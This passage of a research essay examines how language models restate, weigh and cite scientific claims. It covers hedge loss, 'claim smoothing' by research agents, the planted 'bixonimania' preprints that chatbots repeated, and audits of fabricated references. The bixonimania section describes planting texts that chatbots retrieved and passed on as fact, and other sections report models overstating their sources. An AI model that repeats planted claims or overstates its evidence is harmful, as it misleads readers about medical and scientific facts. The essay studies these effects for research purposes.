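Their second experiment is a better test of certainty. They wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from one that called the idea speculative to one that called it a "mathematical fact". The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten had converged on about 4.4.

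The tentative versions became more assertive, but the overconfident ones became less assertive by a larger amount. This is good evidence that models don't always make a claim sound more certain when they restate it. But restating also made wording less useful for judging evidence, because the tentative versions ended at an average of 4.29 and the overconfident ones at 4.54, a difference few readers would notice. If papers about tessarin went through the same process, a chatbot's guess and a careful measurement might end up sounding equally certain.

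Disagreements survived less well. Another passage described three views of how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, the final texts retained fewer than one of the three views on average, and only 59% still mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. In a literature like that on inclusion body myositis, the equivalent would be a summary that no longer mentions that researchers disagree. Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed final texts to people, who rated them as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

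All these chains used one model and a prompt that invited it to leave things out. Some kinds of hedges may also survive better than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined Japanese YouTube videos about health and found that compressing the transcripts mainly removed conversational hedges. Formal hedges were more likely to remain, and in some conditions they became more prominent. Scientific papers mostly use formal hedges, so they may lose fewer hedges when compressed than a conversational video does.

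Some of the same change may be visible in published writing. *SciZoom* (2026) counted ten hedging words, such as "may" and "suggest", in abstracts from machine-learning research. Their frequency fell by 22.8% after language models arrived, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. That is consistent with models removing hedges, but authors in a competitive field may have become bolder on their own. At the earlier rate, a 200-word abstract would contain 0.38 of these words on average, so most abstracts probably had none even before language models.

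### Reports that draw on many sources

A model writing a research report has to weigh claims as well as restate them, because it must reconcile sources that disagree. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for documents and write cited reports. They use "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify.

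Singha Roy and colleagues first extracted each report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one automated agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, while another looked for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge received both sets of evidence, sorted by topic, and scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

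One report concluded that a newer way of generating images "appears more promising" than systems built around Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. Human judges in one of the cited papers preferred the newer method, but a version of Stable Diffusion scored higher on another test in the same paper. Despite the hedge "appears", the report overstated the case because it left out the test that favored Stable Diffusion.

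Some of the systems used models released only weeks before the study. On the largest of its four sets of questions, the results were:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
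| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Although it is a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5 smoothed about half its conclusions, almost twice the share of either OpenAI system. In Peters and Chin-Yee's older test, Claude stayed closest to its sources. The two studies measure different things, but advice to use one company's models for accurate summaries can evidently go out of date.

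Gemini also cited more documents than the OpenAI systems and wrote the longest reports. Within each system, however, the number of documents had almost no relationship to the score, so there is little evidence that reading more makes a system smooth more. Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that systems would do better if they read their sources more fully. That may be true, but GPT-5.6 Luna had one of the best results despite opening only 19% of the pages it cited.

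The test's main limitation for circular citation is that it compares a conclusion only with the documents the report cites. In the β amyloid case, a report that cited the four popular papers and ignored the six critical ones could have scored well. The procedure also doesn't check whether two documents come from the same source. If a report said that several studies link tessarin to Holm's neuropathy, and cited the six texts from the invented example, the agents would find plenty of support and perhaps nothing against it.

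### How credible a claim looks to a model

How models weigh claims is harder to test than how they restate them, because there is no original sentence to compare the answer with. One approach is to ask models and people to rate the same claims. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as that statins reduce the risk of serious heart problems. Each conclusion appeared as a general statement, in the past tense or with a hedge. The raters were 192 laypeople, 240 people with higher degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model completed the survey 50 times.

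The models gave the general statements the highest credibility ratings, though the researchers had predicted that laypeople would. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated them about 1.05 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek about 0.69 higher. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them slightly lower than laypeople did.

A hedge lowered credibility ratings by only 0.14 points on average, and its effect on the two models didn't differ significantly from its effect on laypeople. The wording of a claim mattered much less than who was rating it. Even if every summary kept the hedge, it might make little difference to how credible a model rates the claim.

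These results don't show that the models were too trusting. The conclusions came from top journals, and some, including the one about statins, have a great deal of evidence behind them, so a model that has learned from that evidence may be right to rate them highly. A more revealing test would also include conclusions that later studies had refuted, to see whether the models rated those lower.

The survey also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding about a treatment. Among the people surveyed, 6% chose the flat statement "is an effective treatment" and 64% preferred "This study suggests". DeepSeek mostly agreed with them. ChatGPT-5 chose the flat statement 52% of the time, and one of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message". That preference could do more harm than the high ratings because it affects how the model passes claims on to readers.

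Peters and colleagues presented one sentence at a time, without a source, so their survey can't show whether a model counts copies as separate evidence. A researcher could test this with the earlier example of four papers on tessarin, describing them to a model once as four independent experiments and once as one experiment and three copies. If the model gave the same high probability both times, it would be counting the copies as separate evidence. The researcher could then supply the papers themselves, without the description, to see whether the model could identify the copies itself.

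### Which papers a model chooses to cite

A model also gives weight to a paper by citing it, and it could pick up human authors' preference for papers that are already well cited. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which papers models cite when the signs of fame are removed. They took 120 real papers about training small AI models to imitate larger ones, kept the titles and abstracts, invented the authors' names, shuffled the dates, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short reviews and opinion pieces. For each piece, the model was given 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

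The 12 most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with about 15.6% if the models had chosen papers at random. Each model also left between two and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times.

The models largely favoured the same papers, and the overlap was almost as large between companies as within one. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration. Asking several companies' models for reading suggestions therefore gives much less variety than the number of models implies. Newer and more capable models were no more even-handed, and if anything, the oldest and smallest came closest to favouring no paper over another.

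Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices looked almost exactly like random selection. This evidence is limited because one person made 41 of the experts' 53 selections, and the experts only had to pick papers, while the models also had to write about them. To address the difference in tasks, Alemohammad and colleagues asked the models for only a list, and the models' choices were still concentrated.

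The experts may not have chosen better than the models. Their near-random choices could mean that they found different papers useful for different questions, or that they couldn't tell the papers apart by their abstracts. The models' shared preferences might partly reflect good judgement. Alemohammad and colleagues say their results hold either way, since they measure agreement, not quality.

The limit of ten citations was also essential. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference. A chatbot that names three sources is much more selective than a long review, so a shared preference could matter more in its answers.

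The researchers then let eight of the models cite machine-written papers. After each round, the researchers added the 120 pieces the models had written to the collection, until the original papers made up only a twelfth of it. By then, the originals received 15.6% of the citations, nearly twice their share of the collection. In this setting, the models didn't favour machine-written text over human text. But that may be because the originals were mostly research papers, while the additions were reviews and opinion pieces.

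Alemohammad and colleagues say their experiment "is not a citation-to-exposure feedback loop", though it resembles the citogenesis loop. They picked the papers for each panel at random, so being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again. A search engine that ranked popular papers higher would add that link. The experiment also measured only which papers got cited, so it doesn't show whether a conjecture in one of them came to look better supported.

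Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, studied whole reference lists instead. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of 10,000 published papers and asked it to suggest references from memory. After discarding suggestions that didn't match a real paper, they mapped which of the remaining references cited each other, and did the same for the papers' actual reference lists.

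The two kinds of map had similar structures. A computer program trained to tell them apart by structure was right only 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. It easily distinguished both from lists of random papers in the same field. Giving the program information about the papers' titles and abstracts raised its accuracy to 83%, and a more elaborate program reached 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, produced the same pattern, although its lists were somewhat harder to identify from their content.

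GPT-4o thus tends to suggest papers that cite one another, much as human authors do, since papers on one subject usually build on each other. Ten suggested papers may therefore share a source for the same claim, even if all ten exist and are relevant. Because the structure looks normal, an investigator couldn't rely on the shape of a citation network to show that a model had chosen the references. A simpler clue in some lists was that the suggested papers came out after the paper that was supposed to cite them, which was true of about 6% of GPT-4o's suggestions.

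## Invented terms followed through chatbots and journals

Researchers can choose what a model reads in a laboratory, but to find out what a chatbot picks up from the open web, someone can publish a marker, which is a word or detail so unusual that any later text containing it probably comes from the same source. "Brazilian aardvark" became a marker by accident, and in 2024 a medical researcher in Sweden created one deliberately.

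### A disease with its own warnings

Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg teaches students of medicine and psychology. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says few of them understood where language models get their information, so she decided to show them by inventing a disease and following it. The disease, "bixonimania," supposedly turns eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Its name is a clue that it is fake, because the suffix "mania" belongs to psychiatry.

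In mid-March 2024 she posted twice about the disease on Medium, a blogging site. Two preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed, followed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) went online on 26 April, eleven days after submission. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) went online on 6 May, two days after submission.

Both papers were on Preprints.org, a real server supported by the publisher MDPI, but accounts differ on where she posted them. *Bixonimania*, in the newsletter aicentral, names SciProfiles, a networking site for researchers. MDPI also runs SciProfiles, which may explain the mix-up. The Greek newspaper article *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (To Vima, 2026) describes a fictional academic network.

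The papers contain many warnings that they are fake. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name means roughly "lying loser", works at a university that doesn't exist. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* labels one of its own references as fictional and calls its 92% accuracy impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. *Bixonimania* recruits "Fifty made-up individuals" and sorts them by skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Both papers credit their funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

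Most of these jokes are in the body of the papers or the acknowledgements. The abstracts look much more normal, although they define blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is actually green to red, and one mentions the odd skin types. Neither abstract says that the disease is invented, so a person or search tool that used only the abstracts could easily miss this.

### What the chatbots had read

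Chatbots gave their first answers about bixonimania within weeks. According to To Vima, Microsoft's Copilot described it on 13 April 2024 as an interesting and relatively rare condition. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and advised seeing an ophthalmologist, and that Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave a prevalence of one person in 90,000. ChatGPT used the name when users described their symptoms.

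Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment with model training in mind. She knew that developers use Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out. But training is too slow to explain answers that appeared within weeks, so the chatbots probably found the texts by searching the web.

If To Vima's date is right, Copilot gave its answer two days before she submitted the first preprint, so it can only have used the blog posts. But Copilot's answer is also the weakest evidence of the four, because a chatbot could call almost any unfamiliar disease interesting and relatively rare without having read about it.

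Perplexity's figure is much better evidence, because the same number appears in the first preprint's abstract and nobody would arrive at it by chance. But one of the blog posts had a title about how many people have bixonimania, so it may have given the same number. If Osmanovic Thunström had used a different number in each text, Perplexity's answer would have shown which text it came from.

The experiment also had no control claim. She could have invented a second disease, published nothing about it, and asked the chatbots about both. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some of the published answers came from direct questions about bixonimania. If a chatbot had described the unpublished disease just as confidently, its answer about bixonimania might also have just followed the question's premise. Such a control matters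 most for vague answers like Copilot's and hardly at all for a specific figure like one in 90,000.

When she gave only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out, said she spent a lot of time in front of screens, and mentioned that she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. By then she had supplied the disease's supposed cause herself. A patient who asked about red eyes and stopped at the first answer would probably never have heard of bixonimania.

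### One sentence in a journal

On 27 November 2024, the disease appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) describe 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, seen at a hospital in northern India. In the discussion section, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, "linked to blue light exposure", and add that research on the mechanism is under way. They cite the second preprint for this.

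The citation gave Banchhor and colleagues a possible explanation for a difference among their own patients. Those with mild darkening spent an average of 3.1 hours a day in front of a screen, and those with severe darkening spent 6.6 hours. But the researchers hadn't measured blue light or compared the patients with a control group, so their study provided no evidence that bixonimania exists. A later author could still cite it as a clinical study of 250 patients that mentions bixonimania.

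The sentence says the disease is "linked to" blue light, which is weaker than the preprint's claim that its results suggest blue light causes it. A test that looked only for lost hedges would therefore have passed the sentence. But the sentence omits every sign that the trial was fictional. It also turns the preprint's statement that more research "is warranted" into a statement that research was under way, though the disease didn't exist and nobody was studying it.

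The citing authors referenced the second preprint, which mentions its made-up participants in the section on study design, so anyone who had read that far should have noticed. In interviews and articles, people usually quote the line about the entire paper being made up as proof that the citing authors can't have read their source, but that line is in the first preprint.

According to aicentral, Osmanovic Thunström suspects that the citation came from researchers who compiled references with AI tools and didn't check them. She inferred this from the general rise in fake references and did not observe it. An ordinary search for papers on screens and dark eyelids could also have turned up the preprint, and researchers filled the β amyloid network with dead-end citations without using a chatbot. If Banchhor and colleagues did find the preprint through a search engine, the invented disease reached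 chatbots and the journal by separate routes.

She also says that the Cureus paper made chatbots treat the disease as more real, since a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is the most important claim in the story because it would complete the loop. But the chatbots were already repeating claims about the disease seven months before the paper came out. Supporting her claim would require evidence that their answers became more confident after November 2024 or started citing the paper, and the published answers show neither.

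### After the story broke

Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after Nature contacted the journal while preparing a feature on the experiment. The retraction notice, which Tangermann quotes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". One of the other two may be a paper on the concept of stress that Banchhor and colleagues cite for a sign of thyroid disease. Nature published its feature on 7 April, and three days later Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for almost two years.

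In March, ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was probably "made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific", but a few days later it said the condition was real. Perplexity was still calling it an emerging disease, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

About a month after the feature, the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT about the disease. It didn't recognise the word and suggested a misspelling, niche slang or a joke, which the column takes as a sign that the system had "wised up". ChatGPT probably answered without searching, because by then a web search would have found plenty of articles explaining the hoax. If it had learned much from the preprints in training, it should at least have recognised the word. This is one answer from an unnamed version, but it is weak evidence that the chatbots of 2024 found bixonimania through retrieval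 rather than training.

Publicity also means that nobody can repeat the experiment with the same word. A chatbot that calls bixonimania a hoax today may be repeating a news story, so its answer doesn't show whether it could have spotted the fake preprints.

The coverage added some errors. aicentral says the journal took nearly two years to retract the paper, but it took 16 months. Several outlets imply that multiple papers cited the preprints, but they identify only the one in Cureus. In May 2026 a popular thread on social media claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. aicentral points out that 40 million is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health every day.

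### Vegetative electron microscopy

Some markers arise by accident. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathatus commented on the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about removing ibuprofen from waste water. No such technique exists. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* found nearly two dozen articles that referred to it or to a "vegetative electron microscope". Most of the articles that investigators found first had authors from Iran.

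One of two explanations for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" comes from Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers. He noticed that a 1959 article printed in two columns has "vegetative" in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would join them. He suggested that an AI model had learned the phrase from the scan and that a network of fraudsters had then copied the model's text from paper to paper.

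The other explanation, a translation error, fits the evidence better. Gizmodo and ZME Science both report that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. ZME Science also mentions papers from 2017 and 2019 that contain the phrase, years before ChatGPT. When MDPI corrected one of the later papers, it changed "vegetative" to "scanning".

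If both things happened, two unrelated errors produced the same meaningless phrase, so a shared mistake doesn't necessarily prove copying. One Farsi speaker could misread the dot in 2017 and another in 2022 without either having seen the other's paper.

This case had other signs of a common source, though. The waste-water paper matched a Farsi advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered places on its author list for sale. Papers produced this way often reuse text, which would spread the phrase without the papers citing one another. A citation network would not show this. To find such papers, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches 130 million articles every week for known phrases, now including this one.

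Publishers responded differently. Springer Nature retracted the waste-water paper in 2024, but for several problems, including compromised peer review and irrelevant references. MDPI issued its correction. Elsevier defended a 2024 paper whose senior author was one of its editors. The journal's editor-in-chief told the company that the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but Magazinov pointed out that the sample was cellulose made by bacteria, not plants.

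A researcher can test whether a model learned the phrase in training by turning off its search tool, giving it a passage from the 1959 article or a sentence about preparing a sample, and seeing how it continues. If the model writes "vegetative electron microscopy" much more often than chance would allow, the phrase was in its training data. Comparing models of different ages would show roughly when the phrase entered the data. But the test can't show that any particular author got the phrase from the model, since the author could have picked it up from the same papers the model was trained on.

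The phrase also differs from the tessarin hypothesis because it makes no claim about the world. A model that repeats it has only picked up a bad name for a microscope. To see a model mistake copies for evidence, we would need a marker attached to a claim that can be more or less probable.

### The man with a heart in his abdomen

A case from 2025 shows how a joke can end up in the medical literature. A paper in the journal Medicine described a patient with "ectopia cordis interna", or Tin Man syndrome, whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* explains that the paper was plagiarised from an April Fools' joke about ten years old. The authors couldn't provide the documentation the journal requested. The journal retracted the paper and five more of their case reports, including one on lung cancer and one on a heart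 defect, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

The Tin Man case is in one respect worse than bixonimania, although no chatbot seems to have been involved. Banchhor and colleagues cited their source, so a suspicious reader could open it and see the mention of the Starfleet Academy. The Tin Man paper claimed to report its authors' own patient, so someone following citations back from a later article would have reached what looked like primary data and stopped.

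### The five links

None of these cases began with a model, and each shows only part of the loop:

| Link | Bixonimania | Vegetative electron microscopy | Tin Man syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model makes a conjecture | No, a researcher invented it | No, it probably came from scanning and translation errors | No, it was a joke |
| It enters a publication | Yes, two preprints and then a journal | Yes, nearly two dozen articles | Yes, a case report |
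| It loses its hedge and provenance | Yes, the journal paper left out every warning | It had no hedge, and its origin is still uncertain | Yes, the joke became a real patient |
| Others cite it | One known paper | Authors repeated it without citing a source | None known |
| A model takes the copies as support | Chatbots repeated the claim, but nobody showed that the journal paper made them more confident | Not shown | Not shown |

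Bixonimania comes closest, because it is the only case in which chatbots demonstrably passed on the claim, and Perplexity's answer contained a detail from the planted texts. But those texts presented the invented disease as established, with patients, measurements and a randomised trial. A chatbot's conjecture in a discussion section would have much less apparent support, so search tools and other authors might be less likely to repeat it.

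### Following a model's own guess

A better experiment would start with a harmless hypothesis that a model actually produced. Researchers might turn off a model's search tool and ask it why a common moss grows thicker on some garden walls than on others. They would keep a dated record of the conversation and the model's version, then publish the suggestion in a short paper under an unusual but truthful name, such as "the lantern hypothesis", as a marker. If several texts discussed it, each could use a slightly different name.

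The researchers would then ask several chatbots the same questions every week. Some questions would mention the hypothesis, and others would be only about moss. They would ask each question twice, once with search on and once with it off, to separate retrieval from training. They would also ask the chatbots to estimate how probable the hypothesis is. If that estimate rose whenever another paper repeated the idea, with no new measurements of moss, the researchers would have observed the last link directly and could begin to estimate *g*.

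This study would need a control even more than the bixonimania experiment did, because a chatbot asked about moss next year might produce the same conjecture without drawing on the paper. So the researchers should collect, say, 40 conjectures, publish 20 chosen at random, and keep the rest private. Suppose chatbots initially mention each conjecture in 4% of answers, and a year later they mention the published ones in 30% and the private ones in 6%. Publication would then account for 24 percentage points of the 26-point rise in mentions of the published conjectures, and the other two would have occurred without it.

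When an author cited one of the papers, the researchers would ask where the reference came from. An author who remembered and was willing to say could settle whether a chatbot had supplied it.

One objection to planting claims is that it pollutes the literature. Osmanovic Thunström took this seriously. She consulted doctors and patients, chose a mild complaint and filled the papers with warnings, and the Hindustan Times column says she had ethics oversight. Still, chatbots gave a false diagnosis to people who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. Banchhor and colleagues hadn't agreed either, and they lost a paper based on 250 real patients, though they should have read what they cited.

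Ethically, researchers running such experiments should correct the record as soon as another author repeats the claim, but then nobody can observe how it spreads from there. Waiting longer produces better data, but they should expect it to also do more harm, because the claim will be copied more often and some copies will be impossible to remove.

Publishing only true statements would avoid much of this. The moss paper could say that a named model suggested the hypothesis on a given date and that nobody has tested it. Nobody who read the paper would be misled, and if other authors repeated the hypothesis without the warning, that would be a result. The warning might make people less likely to repeat the idea, so the study would probably underestimate how far an unlabelled conjecture spreads. The researchers should also choose questions they can answer easily, so that at the end they can measure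 the moss and publish what they find.

Researchers could also avoid planting anything. Scientists already ask chatbots for ideas, and some would presumably agree to save their conversations and let researchers track what happened to the suggestions. These volunteers would probably be more careful than most, and few of their ideas might ever be cited, so the study would have to be large. But researchers would be tracking hypotheses that people wanted to publish anyway, and they would have a record of the private conversations that are normally missing when someone tries to trace a claim.

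## Counts of machine-written claims and references in the literature

Without saved conversations, researchers have to estimate from the papers how much model output reaches the literature. They have mostly counted words that models overuse and references to works that don't exist. These counts give some idea of how often model output gets into papers and how often authors include it without checking it, but they don't count models' hypotheses.

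### Papers written with a model's help

Language models use some words, such as "delve" and "pivotal", far more often than scientists did before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 2025 Liang and colleagues used such differences to study more than a million papers, and found double-digit percentages of model-modified text in computer science. Newer estimates are much higher. For *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak examined 1.19 million biomedical papers and estimated that a model had helped write 77% of those from 2025, and 89% of those from December of that year.

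They started with 379 marker words and extended each word's trend from 2018–2022 to predict what share of later papers would contain it if nobody used a model. Call the predicted share *p*, the actual share *q*, and the share of papers written with a model's help β. Even if every one of those papers contained the word, β would have to be at least

(q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% predicted by the trend. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word gives a minimum of about 25% of abstracts written with a model's help. Groups of words give higher minimums, and the researchers used the highest reliable one as their estimate. For 2024, earlier studies that only subtracted the predicted frequency from the observed one put the share at 12–16%, while this method gives 31% for abstracts and 52%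 for full papers.

A paper counts toward the 89% even if a model edited only one paragraph. For random passages of 255 words, the December estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Authors speculate in discussion sections, as the student did about tessarin, but a model that edited a paragraph there didn't necessarily supply the idea in it. Much of the use is probably help with English, since the estimate for 2025 was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere.

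The method depends on guessing how people would write today if models didn't exist. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) counted marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers and compared them with papers from before 2020 and with 392 papers whose authors said they had used a model. Their main estimate is that 54% of papers from 2025 were written with model assistance, but another assumption about how human writing has changed raises this to about 80%, and the lowest estimate from any of their tests is 36%.

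Only 0.81% of the 2025 astronomy papers disclosed using a model, about one disclosure for every 66 papers that showed signs of model use. Almost all authors who disclosed it said they had used the model to improve their language. Authors who didn't disclose it may have used models for more than that. The signs are becoming less common as authors learn to avoid the giveaway words, so these estimates will probably get less reliable.

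A word count can't detect the tessarin hypothesis. The student got the idea from a chatbot but could have written the sentence without its help, in which case the paper would look entirely human-written. Another author might have a model rewrite every paragraph of a paper whose ideas and measurements are all their own.

### References to works that don't exist

Fabricated references are better evidence of unchecked output, because an author who had looked for the cited work would have noticed that it wasn't there. Occasionally, somebody can trace one to a model. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature, describes one such case. Guillaume Cabanac, who built the Problematic Paper Screener, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted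 in 2021, but it named Nature as the journal and gave the wrong identifier. One of the dental paper's authors said that a language model had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected it in March 2026.

The largest audit is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They took 111 million references from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and searched for each title in two large databases. They removed references to websites and other non-academic sources and looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Typos and obscure publishers make some real works hard to find, so they measured how often this happened before language models and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed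 Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

Their widely quoted total of 146,932 fake references for 2025 is an estimate based on these rates, not a count of individually identified references. The data ended in August, and the researchers assumed the trend would continue until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they had examined only a tenth of recent papers and evidently scaled up the result.

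*Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The team checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title didn't match the paper its PubMed identifier pointed to and four databases had no record of the title. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

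The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references, although both cover PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 works out at about 1,400 per 10,000 papers, while Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of that year.

This 27-fold gap most likely arose because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so their audit could include it only if the reference carried a made-up identifier or another paper's. They describe the 23% of references they left out as mostly websites, books and other unindexed material, but those references probably also include most of the invented papers.

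Topaz and colleagues' count is therefore best treated as a minimum, even though about 9% of the references they flagged were probably not fabrications. Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate conservative, but it could be too high. If real works have become harder to find in the databases since 2022, they would have counted the additional works they couldn't find as fabrications.

The two audits agree much more closely on timing, as both found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Topaz's team attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release to the 100 to 200 days that publication takes. That can't be the whole explanation, because 200 days after the release was June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues saw the same late rise on preprint servers, where papers appear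 much faster. They suggest the cause was a newer generation of tools that search the web and compile references.

Neither audit can show that a model invented any particular reference. Topaz's team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake papers. Two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. But the timing points to models, and so does Zhao and colleagues' finding that arXiv subfields with more model-like writing have more untraceable references (a correlation of 0.44).

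Journals don't seem to remove many of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Reviews had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, which matters because so many of the citation paths in Greenberg's β amyloid network passed through reviews.

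### Why the totals differ

Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to screen about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and they couldn't decide about the other 13. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference.

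The figure is rough because five large publishers don't represent all publishers, and smaller ones have less money for checks. The count of 65 is probably too low even for this sample, since the software rated a few hundred more publications as somewhat risky and nobody checked those by hand.

Other researchers have audited computer-science conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, an AI-detection company that scanned 4,841 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers 17,842 papers on computational linguistics. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, checked 2.2 million references at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Together with the audits above and the earlier study of supercomputing conferences, they give these figures for 2025:

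| Audit | What it counted | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | References with a PubMed identifier whose title was in none of four databases | 0.22% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | Probable fabrications that GPTZero's staff confirmed | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Untraceable works, and real works with seriously wrong details | 1.6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Works that didn't seem to exist, in the 100 most suspicious publications | 1.6% |
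| *HalluCitation Matters* | Works that nobody could identify by hand | 2.6% |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Titles missing from the cited location, including rephrased titles of real papers | 3.7% |

Some of the spread in these counts is probably real, because computer scientists took up language models early. But the counts also depend heavily on how each audit defines a fabricated reference. Cabanac's preprint exists, so the dental paper's reference to it might count as a fabrication in one audit and a clerical error in another. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, is stricter than most. It found 239 references without a matching title but treated these as candidates, and counted a reference as fabricated only if some of its details could be shown to be invented.

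Faulty software can also inflate a count. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models were "phantoms" that couldn't be resolved. He later rechecked the references using the papers' source files. The revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports that none of the 939 supposed phantoms was fabricated. Among other faults, his first program had read past the end of valid identifiers and then failed to find them.

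The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first program had missed all of them, and nine were in papers from which it had failed to extract any references. Nine of the 13 mixed a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of those had the real work's arXiv number, so a program that checked only whether the number existed would have passed them.

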